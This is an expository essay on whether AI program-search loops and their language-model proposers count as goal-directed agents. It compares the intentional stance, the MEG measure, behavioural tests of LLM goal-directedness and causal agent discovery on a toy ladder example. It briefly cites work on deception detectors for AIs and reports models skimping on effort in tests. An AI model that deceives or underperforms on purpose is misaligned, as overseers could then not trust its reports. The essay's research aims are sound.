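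The agent explanation succeeds largely because it is compared with a weak mechanical one. Anyone who has read the ladder's rules can give a better mechanical explanation: the loop keeps whichever program scores higher until nothing improves. This predicts both results with certainty. If it is the only device on the list, the probability of "agent" drops to 0.08. If the tester also lists only one agent, which seeks high scores and never errs, the probability is 0.5. Both explanations then predict both results with certainty, so the verdict depends entirely on how plausible each was beforehand.

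Orseau and colleagues suggest basing this prior plausibility on length. An explanation that takes ℓ bits to write down gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves the weight. On the ladder, "it keeps the better program" and "it seeks the best program" are about equally long, so the loop is in the same position as Dennett's thermostat.

A real loop looks more like AlphaGo. The loop's control code is short, but a full mechanical description must also include the proposer's weights, and a large language model has billions of them. The agent explanation, "It seeks a high score", is far shorter, even with the scorer's code included in full.

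This comparison is unfair, however, because the two descriptions don't predict the same things. The weights, prompt and random numbers together determine the exact text of every program the loop tries. "It seeks a high score" predicts far less. Orseau and colleagues' agent model computes the best action for each goal, which is easy on a small grid but impossible for the cap set problem, where people run the search because nobody knows the best program. An observer who wants to predict the text needs the weights under either explanation.

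The goal alone is enough to predict that the score will rise and not fall, but so is the control code without the weights. Neither is enough to predict how fast the score will rise or where it will stop. For example, few of FunSearch's runs on the cap set problem found the record set, and no one could have predicted that from "it seeks a high score." The agent explanation is therefore not clearly shorter than the mechanical one at either level of detail.

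An explanation based on the goal might predict better than a mechanical one at some intermediate level, such as predicting which of several kinds of change the proposer will make. Nobody seems to have measured this on a real loop.

Orseau and colleagues also point out that description length can favor agents only up to a limit. If devices include all computable rules, one of them is an interpreter, a general program that takes in a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. Describing an agent as a device then takes at most the length of the interpreter plus the length of the goal. A search loop is a rough interpreter of this kind, since it takes in a scorer and produces programs that score well.

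The limit matters less if the observer also penalizes explanations that take a long time to compute, but this creates the opposite problem. Everything may start to look like an agent, because the penalty leaves out the computation the agent model needs to find the best action. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals. This is reasonable, but it shows how much the answer can depend on how the observer sets the penalties.

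### Can behavior distinguish agents at all?

Simon McGregor, listed as McGregor McGill on the 2018 paper, later came to doubt that any such test could work, even in principle. He belongs to a research program on *as-if agency*, whose members study what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, without settling whether it really is one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system purely by its behavior, meaning the probabilities of its outputs after any sequence of inputs. The paper then pairs the system with an imagined environment, which includes a condition for success and need not resemble the real environment. If the system's behavior maximizes the chance of succeeding at least once in the imagined environment, an observer may treat the system as having the corresponding beliefs and goal.

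They prove that every system has at least a trivial reading of this sort, and that a system's behavior is the *only* best behavior for some imagined environment exactly when the behavior is deterministic. One direction of the proof is very simple. For any deterministic system, we can imagine an environment in which success becomes permanently impossible as soon as the system does anything else. For example, a proposer that always offered the upper neighbor would be perfectly rational if it believed that offering the lower one even once would make success impossible.

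If every deterministic system is the ideal agent for some goal and some beliefs, then ideal behavior can't distinguish agents from non-agents. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), therefore questions whether the two can be told apart in the way the 2018 test assumes.

The result is less damaging than it sounds, because the 2018 test weighs each goal by how plausible it was beforehand rather than accepting any goal that fits. A goal that spells out the system's whole behavior is about as long as the device description, so it gains nothing. McGregor and colleagues suspect that such readings are rarely if ever useful, and they acknowledge that their framework can't yet determine which readings are better. Their theorem does show that excluding silly readings depends entirely on the list of goals and their weights. The ladder shows the same dependence on a small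 scale, since the fixed-habit proposer went from 0.06 to 0.55 when the list got longer.

The theorem changes for systems with limited memory, which matters for a frozen proposer. In a well-known puzzle, an absent-minded driver must turn off at the second exit but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. His best plan is to turn off at random with a certain probability. Random behavior can therefore be the single best behavior for a system without memory. A frozen proposer that gets the same prompt twice has no record of its first answer, and if it always gave the same answer, the second call would be wasted. Some of the randomness in its output could therefore be good strategy, and a tester shouldn't count every departure from the most promising program as an error.

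Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similarly skeptical conclusion by a different argument. They mainly criticize maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a related measure that compares predictions based on a goal with random choice. They argue that such measures can only show how well a model fits a system, and that several readings can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. One of their reasons is that goals can always be made more specific. For example, a record of wins may fit both the goal of winning a tennis match and the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes. An AlphaEvolve customer could similarly ask whether the loop seeks a high score or a high score with few changes to the starting code.

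People can often work out what an animal believes because they have a fair idea of what it wants, such as food or safety. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that people usually know neither the beliefs nor the goals of a language model. A proposer that offers a worse program may not be aiming for a high score, or it may be aiming for one and have misjudged the program. Levine makes the general point that, without further assumptions, behavior alone can't reveal both a goal and a model of the world, because many pairs of the two produce the same behavior.

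### Reading stored programs as beliefs

Looking inside the system can help narrow the possibilities. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume the observer knows exactly how the system works and ask whether its internal states can count as beliefs. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent must act without seeing the full state of the world.) The observer proposes a map from each internal state to a set of probabilities about some hidden fact. The map is acceptable only if, whenever an input changes the internal state, the new state's probabilities are the ones Bayes' rule would give. To count as an agent, the system must also always take the best action given those probabilities and some reward.

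In their worked example, a machine stores one number between 0 and 1 and updates it with each input. It outputs 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and 2 otherwise. If the observer reads the number as the probability that a hidden variable is 1, every update follows Bayes' rule, and the outputs solve a decision problem published decades earlier. The machine never receives the reward, which exists only in the observer's interpretation.

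The ladder's loop stores the current program and its score. Suppose the hidden fact is which scorer is in force. Program 3 scores 3 under A and 12 under B, and no program scores the same under both, so an observer can read "program 3, score 3" as certainty that the scorer is A. Later scores never contradict this, so the updating condition holds. If the goal is to reach the best program quickly, something certain of the scorer should offer the better neighbor every time. The score-reading proposer does so only 80 percent of the time, so its actions fail the test. A proposer that always offered the better neighbor would pass, and the stored program and score would then count as the loop's belief about the scorer.

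The most obvious candidates for beliefs in FunSearch are its probabilities of selecting each cluster of programs. Suppose an observer reads each one as the probability that the cluster will lead to the best program. If a hundred attempts to build on a cluster all produced invalid programs, Bayes' rule would normally lower that probability. But a cluster's selection probability depends on its own score and not on how its descendants did, so those failures don't change it. The selection probabilities do change when the selector's temperature falls, regardless of what the new programs reveal. When the temperature jumps back up, the supposed beliefs become less confident even though no evidence has been lost.

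Another map might do better, but it would have to account for the regular clearing of islands, which erases the evidence their programs provided. Bayes' rule allows this loss only if the erased programs had no bearing on the hidden fact, or if the fact may have changed since. Biehl and Virgo's definition requires exact updating, so a loop that roughly follows the evidence fails it, as does one that ignores the evidence. They chose the strict version for its precision and don't claim it is realistic for living things. The stored programs could still work as approximate beliefs, but testing that would require a definition that specifies how much error to allow.

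## Measuring how well a goal predicts each component's choices

One proposer might follow the score 80 percent of the time and another 99 percent. Both could pass as agents, although the second pursues the score much more closely. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers a measure that captures this difference, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Like the work of Orseau and colleagues, it builds on Dennett's intentional stance. MEG is how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by treating every option as equally likely.

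### How the measure works

The tester first chooses a *decision variable*, the choice to explain, and a *target variable*, what the choice may be aimed at. A utility function then assigns a number to each value of the target. In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves one way. The decision is the direction, the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, and the utility is +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't.

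The next step is to work out how something with that goal would behave. It might be clumsy, so it would be too strict to assume perfect choices. For every average utility that is attainable at all, the method takes the most random way of choosing that attains it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the level of success. For a single decision, these ways of choosing all have the form

q_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

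where s is what the system observes, d is an option, and E[U | d, s] is the average utility of taking it. At β = 0 the choice is random. A larger β favors better options more strongly, and a negative β favors worse ones.

The tester then finds the β that best predicts the system's actual choices and subtracts the score of the uniform guess. With n options,

MEG = max_β E[log q_β(d | s) − log(1/n)],

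where the average is over the choices the system really makes. If there are several decisions, their terms are added together. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat.

If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting rule also goes toward it with probability 0.8. The average log probability it assigns to the mouse's choices is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for the uniform guess, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always goes toward the cheese, MEG is 0.69 nats.

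MacDermott and colleagues prove that rescaling the utility doesn't change MEG, since doubling the utility halves the best β. They also prove that MEG lies between zero and the sum of ln n over the decisions. Random choices score zero, and a system that always takes the uniquely best option scores the maximum. MEG is also zero if the decision can't affect the target, whatever the system does.

They tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward it. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for each cliff square and loses 1 for every other square. In one experiment, the agent acted at random on a set share of steps and took the best action on the rest. MEG toward the true reward was 2.4 nats when that share was 10 percent, 0.95 at 30 percent and 0.2 at 50 percent.

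They also had a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's behavior. This gave much higher figures of 26.1, 11.0 and 2.9 nats. The gap is likely because MEG assumes that an error-prone agent makes fewer mistakes where they have worse consequences, whereas this agent was just as error-prone beside the cliff as elsewhere.

In the other experiment, the agent always acted optimally, and the goal grew from one square to four. MEG toward the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8 before rising slightly to 18.9. Many policies achieve an easy goal, so achieving it is weaker evidence of trying. With the fitted utility functions, MEG stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described this behavior better than the true reward did.

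With a single goal square, the fitted figure was 34.3, lower than the 37.8 for the true reward. If the network can represent the true reward, the fitted figure should be at least as high, but the search can end on a function that isn't the best one, so the fitted figures are only lower bounds.

### Results on the ladder

MacDermott and colleagues did not consider program search, so the figures for the ladder and for FunSearch's selector extend their formula to new cases. The proposer decides which neighbor to offer, and its target is the score of the offered program. The selector decides whether to keep the current program or the offered one, and its target is the score of the program it keeps. The loop decides which of the 16 programs to return, and its target is that program's score. The table gives values in nats per decision, assuming that the proposer has two neighbors to choose from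 and the loop runs to the end.

| Component | Scorer A only | Scorer B only | Both equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind proposer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed-habit proposer | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Score-reading proposer | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Selector | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Loop with any proposer | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

The score-reading proposer is in the same position as the 80 percent mouse. The fixed-habit proposer matches the score-reading one under scorer A, but across both scorers it offers the better program exactly half the time, so the goal of a high score does not help predict its offers.

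It gets 0.19 under scorer B alone, even though it offers the *worse* program 80 percent of the time there. This is because MEG is unsigned, and a negative β predicts these offers as well as a positive β predicts the offers under A. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by arguing that doing consistently badly is no more likely to be an accident than doing consistently well. They also describe a signed version, which would give −0.19. The signed version is better for program search, where nobody would say that a proposer is pursuing high scores if it reliably offers low ones.

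The selector has the highest possible MEG for a choice between two options, even though it only compares two numbers. MEG measures how well a goal predicts a choice, however simple the process that makes the choice. Anyone who thinks a one-line comparison can't have a goal needs a further requirement, such as the ability to reach the goal in several ways.

FunSearch's selector fits the theory even more closely. It picks a cluster of programs with probability proportional to exp(s/T), which is exactly MEG's formula with the score s as the utility and β = 1/T. With two clusters one point apart, its MEG is 0.11 nats at a temperature of 1 and 0.33 at a temperature of 0.5. The selector therefore becomes more goal-directed as the temperature falls and less so each time the temperature jumps back up, even though only T changes.

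The loop's 2.77 nats is ln 16, the maximum for a choice among 16 programs, and even the loop with the blind proposer reaches it. If the tester stops every run after 20 steps, the figures over both scorers become 2.03 nats for the score-reading loop, 0.15 for the blind loop and 0.08 for the fixed-habit loop. By then the blind loop has usually reached a score of about 10, which isn't much better than the average of 7.5 for a program picked at random.

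As in CliffWorld, a more flexible utility function raises the figure. If the utility can be any function of the score, the blind loop's figure rises from 0.15 to 0.57, because "end up with a score near 10" predicts its results better than "get a high score" does. But that goal describes the loop's purpose poorly, and it fits only because the tester stopped the loop halfway.

### How much depends on the tester's choices

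A system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum MEG toward its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say there would be little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes.

One of their theorems makes this more precise. If a decision affects a target only through an intermediate variable, MEG toward that variable is at least as high as MEG toward the target. Under a fixed scorer, a proposer affects the score only through the text of its program, so its MEG toward the text is at least as high as its MEG toward the score, even if it ignores the score.

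A proposer's text is a program that the scorer runs, so the tester can use a consequence of the text, its score, as the target instead. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out that a purely conversational model has no clear line between acting and communicating, and suggests that coding models may be easier to study.

The target must also include any instructions the system takes, MacDermott and colleagues note, or the measure won't capture all of the system's goal-directedness. On the ladder, the scorer serves as the instruction. Suppose the tester records only the number of the offered program and not which scorer is in force. Across both scorers, the score-reading proposer then offers larger and smaller numbers equally often, so its MEG drops to 0. The MEG of the fixed-habit proposer, which prefers large numbers, rises to 0.19.

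The tester must also list what the proposer observes when it chooses. According to *Component-Aware Feedback for Self-Evolving Programs* (2026), the usual prompt shows the program to be changed, a few others that score well or add variety, their scores, and how recent changes affected the score. If the tester left the scores off the list, a proposer that responds to them would look erratic.

MEG also depends on which situations the test includes. If nine runs in ten use scorer A and the tenth uses scorer B, the fixed-habit proposer's MEG toward high scores is 0.12 nats, compared with 0.19 under A alone and 0 for an even split. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can have very different MEG values if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. In a program search, one lucky early program could have this effect by changing every later prompt.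 MacDermott and colleagues suggest that tests by intervention might distinguish real goals from those that merely fit the cases tested.

The amount of computation required is a more basic obstacle. The tester needs to run other policies in the same environment, so the log of a finished search isn't enough. The tester also needs the expected score of every option. There are about 10^940 possible programs of 200 tokens (the small chunks of text that a model writes) with a vocabulary of 50,000. A tester could group these into a few kinds of change, but MEG can depend on how coarse the groups are.

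Real code raises another problem, which doesn't arise on the ladder because every program there works. Suppose only one text in a thousand runs, and those that run get nearly the same score. A proposer that always writes working code but otherwise chooses at random would have a MEG of almost ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, toward a high score, so it would seem strongly goal-directed just because its code runs. A better baseline than the uniform guess would be the same model given prompts without scores, although the result would no longer be MEG as MacDermott and colleagues define it.

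### Can goal-directedness be measured objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it can't. A few of their examples concern the formula itself. In a grid with no cheese, every route is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random is an optimal strategy. The same is true for a stone that wants cheese but can't move, and for a mouse that wants to reach a black hole and will end up there whichever way it goes. An observer can't distinguish pursuing the goal from behaving at random in any of these cases.

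MEG is zero in all three cases because every available choice has the same expected utility, which leaves only the uniform rule. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may resolve the stone example, but they think the result for the black hole depends on how the tester models the mouse's choices. That's true, but the tester would have to decide that something besides reaching the black hole matters, such as the route. The mouse may still want the cheese that isn't there, but a test of behavior can't show whether it does, so zero is the right result if it means "no evidence".

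Their point that a goal can always be made more specific is harder to answer. Would the mouse accept a different piece of cheese, or one it could eat only tomorrow? If someone separated the cheese from its protein, which part would the mouse go for? Similar questions arise for a proposer, which might favor programs that will score well, programs that resemble the best ones in its prompt, or programs that an experienced programmer would admire. All three goals predict its choices equally well unless the tester finds cases where their predictions differ.

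Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice who each choose a move while taking the other's likely move into account. MEG assumes a single decision-maker that no other agent is reasoning about, and models without this assumption quickly require too much computation. This seriously limits MEG's use for groups of interacting agents. It matters less for FunSearch, whose selector and scorer follow fixed rules and don't anticipate the proposer's choices. It could matter for AgenticEvolve, where several language-model agents build on one another's programs.

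MacDermott and colleagues partly concede Rajcic and Søgaard's main claim, that such measures show only how well a model fits a system. They describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and add that a system may have goals even when those variables provide no evidence of them. The two groups still disagree about whether there is any goal-directedness for MEG to be evidence of. Calling MEG evidence also isn't entirely consistent with MacDermott and colleagues' own definition, which implies that having a goal just means being well predicted by it. Under that definition, MEG is goal-directedness itself, relative to those variables, rather than evidence of it.

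The dispute matters less in practice for program search than it might seem. Testers who agree on the variables, the candidate goal and the mix of scorers will calculate the same figure, as with other verdicts that depend on a frame. Rajcic and Søgaard don't consider the measures useless. They mainly ask that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only where they fit.

Rajcic and Søgaard are equally skeptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's raw weights. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard attribute to the many ways of implementing the same goal. This result is weak evidence for such broad skepticism. They acknowledge that the classifiers may be at fault, and information that is hard to find in raw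 weights can be much easier to find in a network's activity as it runs.

### Tests on language models

When the score-reading proposer offers the worse program, it may be unable to tell which is better, or it may be able to tell and not use the ability. MEG doesn't distinguish these cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate willingness from ability by defining goal-directedness as

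GD = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random),

where R is the model's average result, R_random is the result of acting at random, and R_able is the result it would get by making full use of its abilities. A weak model that does its best gets 1, and so does a strong one.

On the ladder, the score-reading proposer offers the better program 80 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for a random choice. If it can always identify the better program when asked directly, its GD is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If it can identify the better program only 80 percent of the time when asked directly, its GD is 1. Its MEG is 0.19 in both cases.

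To estimate R_able, Everitt and colleagues broke tasks into parts and tested each part separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but the measurements were noisy. The researchers first asked the model only to estimate a block's height and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of which blocks it would choose if it made errors of that size, and compared the resulting towers with the ones it actually built.

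"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them. The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a fairly stable property of each model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to make it fully goal-directed.

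The method assumes that a model tries harder on small tasks than on large ones and understands how the parts fit together. The method also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model trained to keep its answers short might skimp on measurements in pursuit of brevity. The models tested are now old, and Everitt and colleagues left out models trained to reason at length because those models often invented the environment's replies. The results may therefore not hold for current proposers.

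In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (ICML 2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues look for the causes of a model's mistakes. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids that it could see in full. The model made an optimal move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the model was responding to the goal's location rather than following a directional habit. The ladder's score-reading and fixed-habit proposers differ in a similar way.

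The model was less reliable when the grid contained something that only looked like a goal. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its non-optimal moves were toward the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A proposer could have similar associations, such as between sophisticated code and good code, and follow them even when the scorer rewards simpler code.

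Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The best probe identified about 70 percent of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. They conclude that many of the model's failures come from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

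That figure probably overstates the case, because with only four possible moves, a wrong map will sometimes make a wrong move look right by chance. Across all moves, the real grid also fit the model's behavior better than the reconstructed one, at about 87 percent against 82.5. When the researchers altered the internal activity directly, the model's moves changed only if they altered every layer at once, and only at certain positions in the text. The probes show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it to choose its moves.

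*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) is an earlier attempt to detect goal-directedness from the inside. It defines goal-directedness as how likely a policy is to come from optimizing a randomly chosen reward, divided by how likely it is to come from a less goal-directed source, such as picking a policy at random. A stricter version uses a reward that is zero almost everywhere, so only a policy that looks far ahead can do well. Xu and Rivera estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart.

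To apply this to language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on math problems, training some on the error from one random token of each answer and others on the error from every token. A classifier learned to distinguish the two groups by their internal activity. It still worked on models fine-tuned with a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens between the two groups. Xu and Rivera call these results preliminary. The classifier clearly detects something about how a model was trained, but there is little reason to think that a model trained on fewer tokens has more of a goal.

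### Applying these tests to a proposer

In the block and grid tests, the models took many actions toward one goal and saw the result of each. The clearest failure that Everitt and colleagues found was that the models took too few measurements. FunSearch's proposer can't fail this way because it can't run anything before it answers. The agents in AgenticEvolve can run experiments, so a tester could check whether they run fewer than they need.

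Separating willingness from ability would be useful for either kind of proposer. A tester could show the model pairs of stored programs, ask which scores higher, and then check whether the programs it writes reflect its correct answers. The results would need careful interpretation, because recognizing a better program is easier than writing one.

A loop's progress does not show how goal-directed its proposer is. In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) ran 1,750 searches in which a model improved a prompt or a short Python function, with at most 8 or 12 evaluations per search. The model revised the best version so far in some searches and always started from the original version in others. Building on the best version raised accuracy by about 24 percentage points with GPT-4.1 mini as the proposer, while switching to the larger GPT-4.1 brought no clear gain on the three tasks where they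 tried it. Most of the tasks involved hidden rules that the model had to learn from its errors, which favors a search that accumulates improvements. Even so, a loop with the same proposer can make rapid progress or very little, depending on what the loop stores.

The wording of the prompt can matter just as much. Yang and Shi added one sentence telling the proposer to copy facts from the feedback into its new version. Accuracy rose from 37 to 86 percent on a task of sorting bank customers' questions into categories, but fell by 6 points on a translation task where the original version already contained the category names. The weights and the scorer stayed the same, so any figure for a proposer's goal-directedness describes the model together with its instructions.

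## Changing the scorer to see which part adapts

A goal can predict a system's choices very well even if the system doesn't make them because of that goal. The selector, for example, has the highest possible MEG although it only compares two numbers. Kenton and colleagues therefore define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects on the world. To apply this definition, a tester changes the effects of a system's actions, gives the system a way to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy changes.

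### The mouse on the ice

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares in a row and chooses to go left or right. The ground is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. A mouse that chooses right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

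and a mouse that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30.

If someone changes the odds so that the cheese is usually on the left, choosing left gives the 0.70. Choosing left is also better if the cheese stays where it was but the mouse now slides the wrong way three times out of four, because heading left will then usually take it to the right. A mouse that knows about either change will switch to left, and this ability to adapt makes it an agent.

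Kenton and colleagues describe the situation with two layers of variables. The ordinary variables describe what happens on one occasion: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which is the rule that produces it. The mechanism variables here are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping on the ice, and the usual location of the cheese. An arrow from one mechanism to another means that changing the first changes the second. In this example, arrows run from the chance of slipping and the usual location of the cheese to the mouse's decision rule.

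The mouse cares about the cheese for its own sake, but about the ice only because slipping affects whether it gets the cheese. If someone handed out cheese regardless of where the mouse ended up, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the ice. Kenton and colleagues use this kind of experiment to identify *terminal* arrows, which start from something the agent values in itself. An arrow from an outcome to a decision rule is terminal if the rule still responds when the tester cuts everything the outcome leads to, but stops responding when the tester cuts everything the decision leads to. The arrow from the cheese meets both conditions, but the arrow from the ice doesn't, because the mouse stops adapting to the ice once the mouse's position no longer affects the cheese.

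### From experiments to decisions and goals

Two algorithms turn this idea into a procedure. The first draws the arrows. For any two variables V and W, the tester sets all the other variables, Y, to fixed values and then changes W from w to w′. There is an arrow from W to V if, for some choice of values,

P(V | do(Y = y, W = w)) ≠ P(V | do(Y = y, W = w′)).

The word "do" means the tester sets the values rather than just observing them. The tester then cuts the relevant links and repeats the comparison to find out which arrows are terminal.

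The second algorithm identifies the agents from the diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility, or goal, if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. If X causes Y and Y causes Z, and none of the three variables' mechanisms responds to the others, there are no terminal arrows and so no agents.

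Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, the two algorithms together recover exactly the right decisions, goals and agents. The proof matters because nobody using the procedure has to know in advance which parts of a system make decisions.

### Running the test on a loop

Kenton and colleagues don't discuss program search, so testing a loop means extending their method. Their closest example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. Its rule for choosing in the second round depends on its first choice and the reward it received. If the modeler leaves out that choice and reward, the reward rule appears to act directly on the second round's choice rule. Merging the rounds then leaves a terminal arrow from the reward to the choice, so the bandit algorithm is an agent that pursues reward. A search loop has the same structure,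 since early scores determine which programs it stores, and those programs shape later ones.

For a loop, the simplest pair of variables is the returned program and its score. The score's mechanism is the scorer. The returned program's mechanism is how often the loop returns each program over many complete runs. The tester runs one batch to completion with scorer A and another with scorer B, keeping the starting program, proposer, selector and number of steps the same. If the two batches return different programs, there is an arrow from the scorer to the loop.

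The next step is to use a constant scorer, which cuts the link between a program and its score by giving every program the same number. The tester runs one batch in which every program scores 0 and another in which every program scores 15. If the loop returns the same mix of programs in both batches, its response to the scorer has disappeared and the arrow is terminal.

A tester has to compare two constant scorers, rather than a constant scorer with scorer A. If the ladder's selector accepted ties, the loop with the fixed-habit proposer would drift upward under any constant scorer and eventually spend about three quarters of its time at program 15, where it also ends up under A. A tester who compared only a constant scorer with A could easily conclude that the scorer hardly matters.

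On real code, a constant scorer must give programs that crash the same score as the rest, or the score would still depend on the program. FunSearch would then put all the programs in a single cluster, where it favors shorter ones, so its search would probably produce shorter code. This shift wouldn't count against FunSearch, because it would happen whatever the constant was.

AlphaEvolve is harder to test because its prompts can include the scores. The language model might rewrite the code drastically if every score is zero and change little if every score is fifteen. The loop would then still respond with the link cut, and the algorithm, applied strictly, would not classify it as an agent. A tester could avoid this by showing the model only which programs did better, as FunSearch does.

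Overwriting a single score is a much weaker test. Suppose a ladder run under scorer A has reached program 7, and the scorer once gives program 8 a score of 0. The selector rejects program 8, the run loses a step, and the loop still returns program 15. If the scorer instead gives program 8 a score of 20, the loop stores that score, no later program can beat it, and the loop returns program 8. The false score changes the result drastically, but the loop hasn't adapted, because it has only applied its usual rule to a wrong number.

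### Results on the ladder

A ladder run normally starts from the worst program, so reversing the scorer also changes the starting point. The tester can start every run at program 7 so that only the scorer changes. The ladder's rules don't cover what the score-reading proposer does when the current program's two neighbors have the same score, so the table assumes it proposes each one half the time.

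| Component | Scorer A | Scorer B | Any constant scorer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop with any proposer | Returns 15 | Returns 0 | Returns 7 | Passes |
| Selector | Keeps the higher score | Keeps the higher score | Keeps the current program, since nothing scores higher | Fails |
| Blind proposer | Offers upper neighbor 50% of the time | 50% | 50% | Fails |
| Fixed-habit proposer | Offers upper neighbor 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | Fails |
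| Score-reading proposer | Offers upper neighbor 80% of the time | 20% | 50% | Disputed |

The loop passes the test with all three proposers, including the blind one. The program it returns changes when the scorer changes, and this adaptation disappears when all programs get the same score.

The selector fails because it always keeps the program with the higher score, and would still do so if someone announced that the user now wanted the lowest. This verdict depends on counting the scores among the selector's inputs. A tester who recorded only the program numbers would see the selector switch from keeping the larger number to keeping the smaller one, and would pass it.

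The blind and fixed-habit proposers fail because changing the scorer doesn't change how they choose. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which extends Kenton and colleagues' work, defines a *non-trivial* agent as one whose rule differs between at least two situations. Neither proposer meets this condition. Without it, the blind proposer could count as an agent that doesn't care what happens, since every choice is equally good for such an agent.

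### Does a frozen proposer adapt?

Starting from program 7, the score-reading proposer mostly offers program 8 under scorer A and program 6 under scorer B. Whether this counts as a change of rule depends on how the tester classifies the scores in the proposer's prompt.

The scores could be observations, like the sight of the cheese on one particular day. In that case, the proposer's frozen weights fix a rule that maps prompts to offers. The first algorithm requires the tester to change the scorer while holding everything else constant, including the prompt. If the tester switches from A to B but shows the model the same prompts as before, the model's offers won't change, so the proposer fails the test.

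This fits what Kenton and colleagues conclude about reinforcement learning. They count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because the policy doesn't adapt when the environment changes.

The scores could instead set the proposer's rule. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because people usually adapt when told that their actions have new consequences, and they point out that telling people this is easy in ordinary language. A prompt full of scored programs gives a language model similar information. In that case, the rule that maps the current program to the next offer changes from "mostly go up" to "mostly go down" when the scores change. The preference for a direction disappears under a constant scorer, so the proposer passes.

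MacDermott and colleagues criticize the method for never defining what makes a variable a mechanism. Their mouse example has the same causal structure as Kenton and colleagues', but no variables labeled as mechanisms. The algorithms find an agent in the labeled version and none in the unlabeled one, although the two are essentially the same model.

Kenton and colleagues have a partial answer, because they distinguish between changing a single trial and changing all of them. This distinction works well for a mouse, which can learn from earlier trials, but is less clear for a prompt. A FunSearch prompt contains two earlier programs, which is hardly a series of trials. The conversation in AgenticEvolve continues through the whole search, so there is a stronger case that the model learns a new rule from it.

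Both ways of classifying the scores have awkward consequences. If everything a system reads is only an observation, a critic can say the same about everything a person hears. The person would then be following one fixed, extremely complicated rule that connects all she has ever heard to what she does next, and she would fail the test too. But if scores can set a system's rule, they also change the selector's rule from "keep the larger number" to "keep the smaller number", and a one-line comparison would be as much an agent as a person is.

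Changes that the scores alone don't reveal are more informative. The tester could make the ladder icy by programming the software to swap the offered neighbor for the opposite one three times out of four, and then tell the proposer about the swaps. Kenton and colleagues analyze a similar case, in which a human can override an agent's actions, and conclude that a rational agent's rule will generally depend on how the overriding works. On the icy ladder, a proposer trying to get the better neighbor through should usually offer the worse one.

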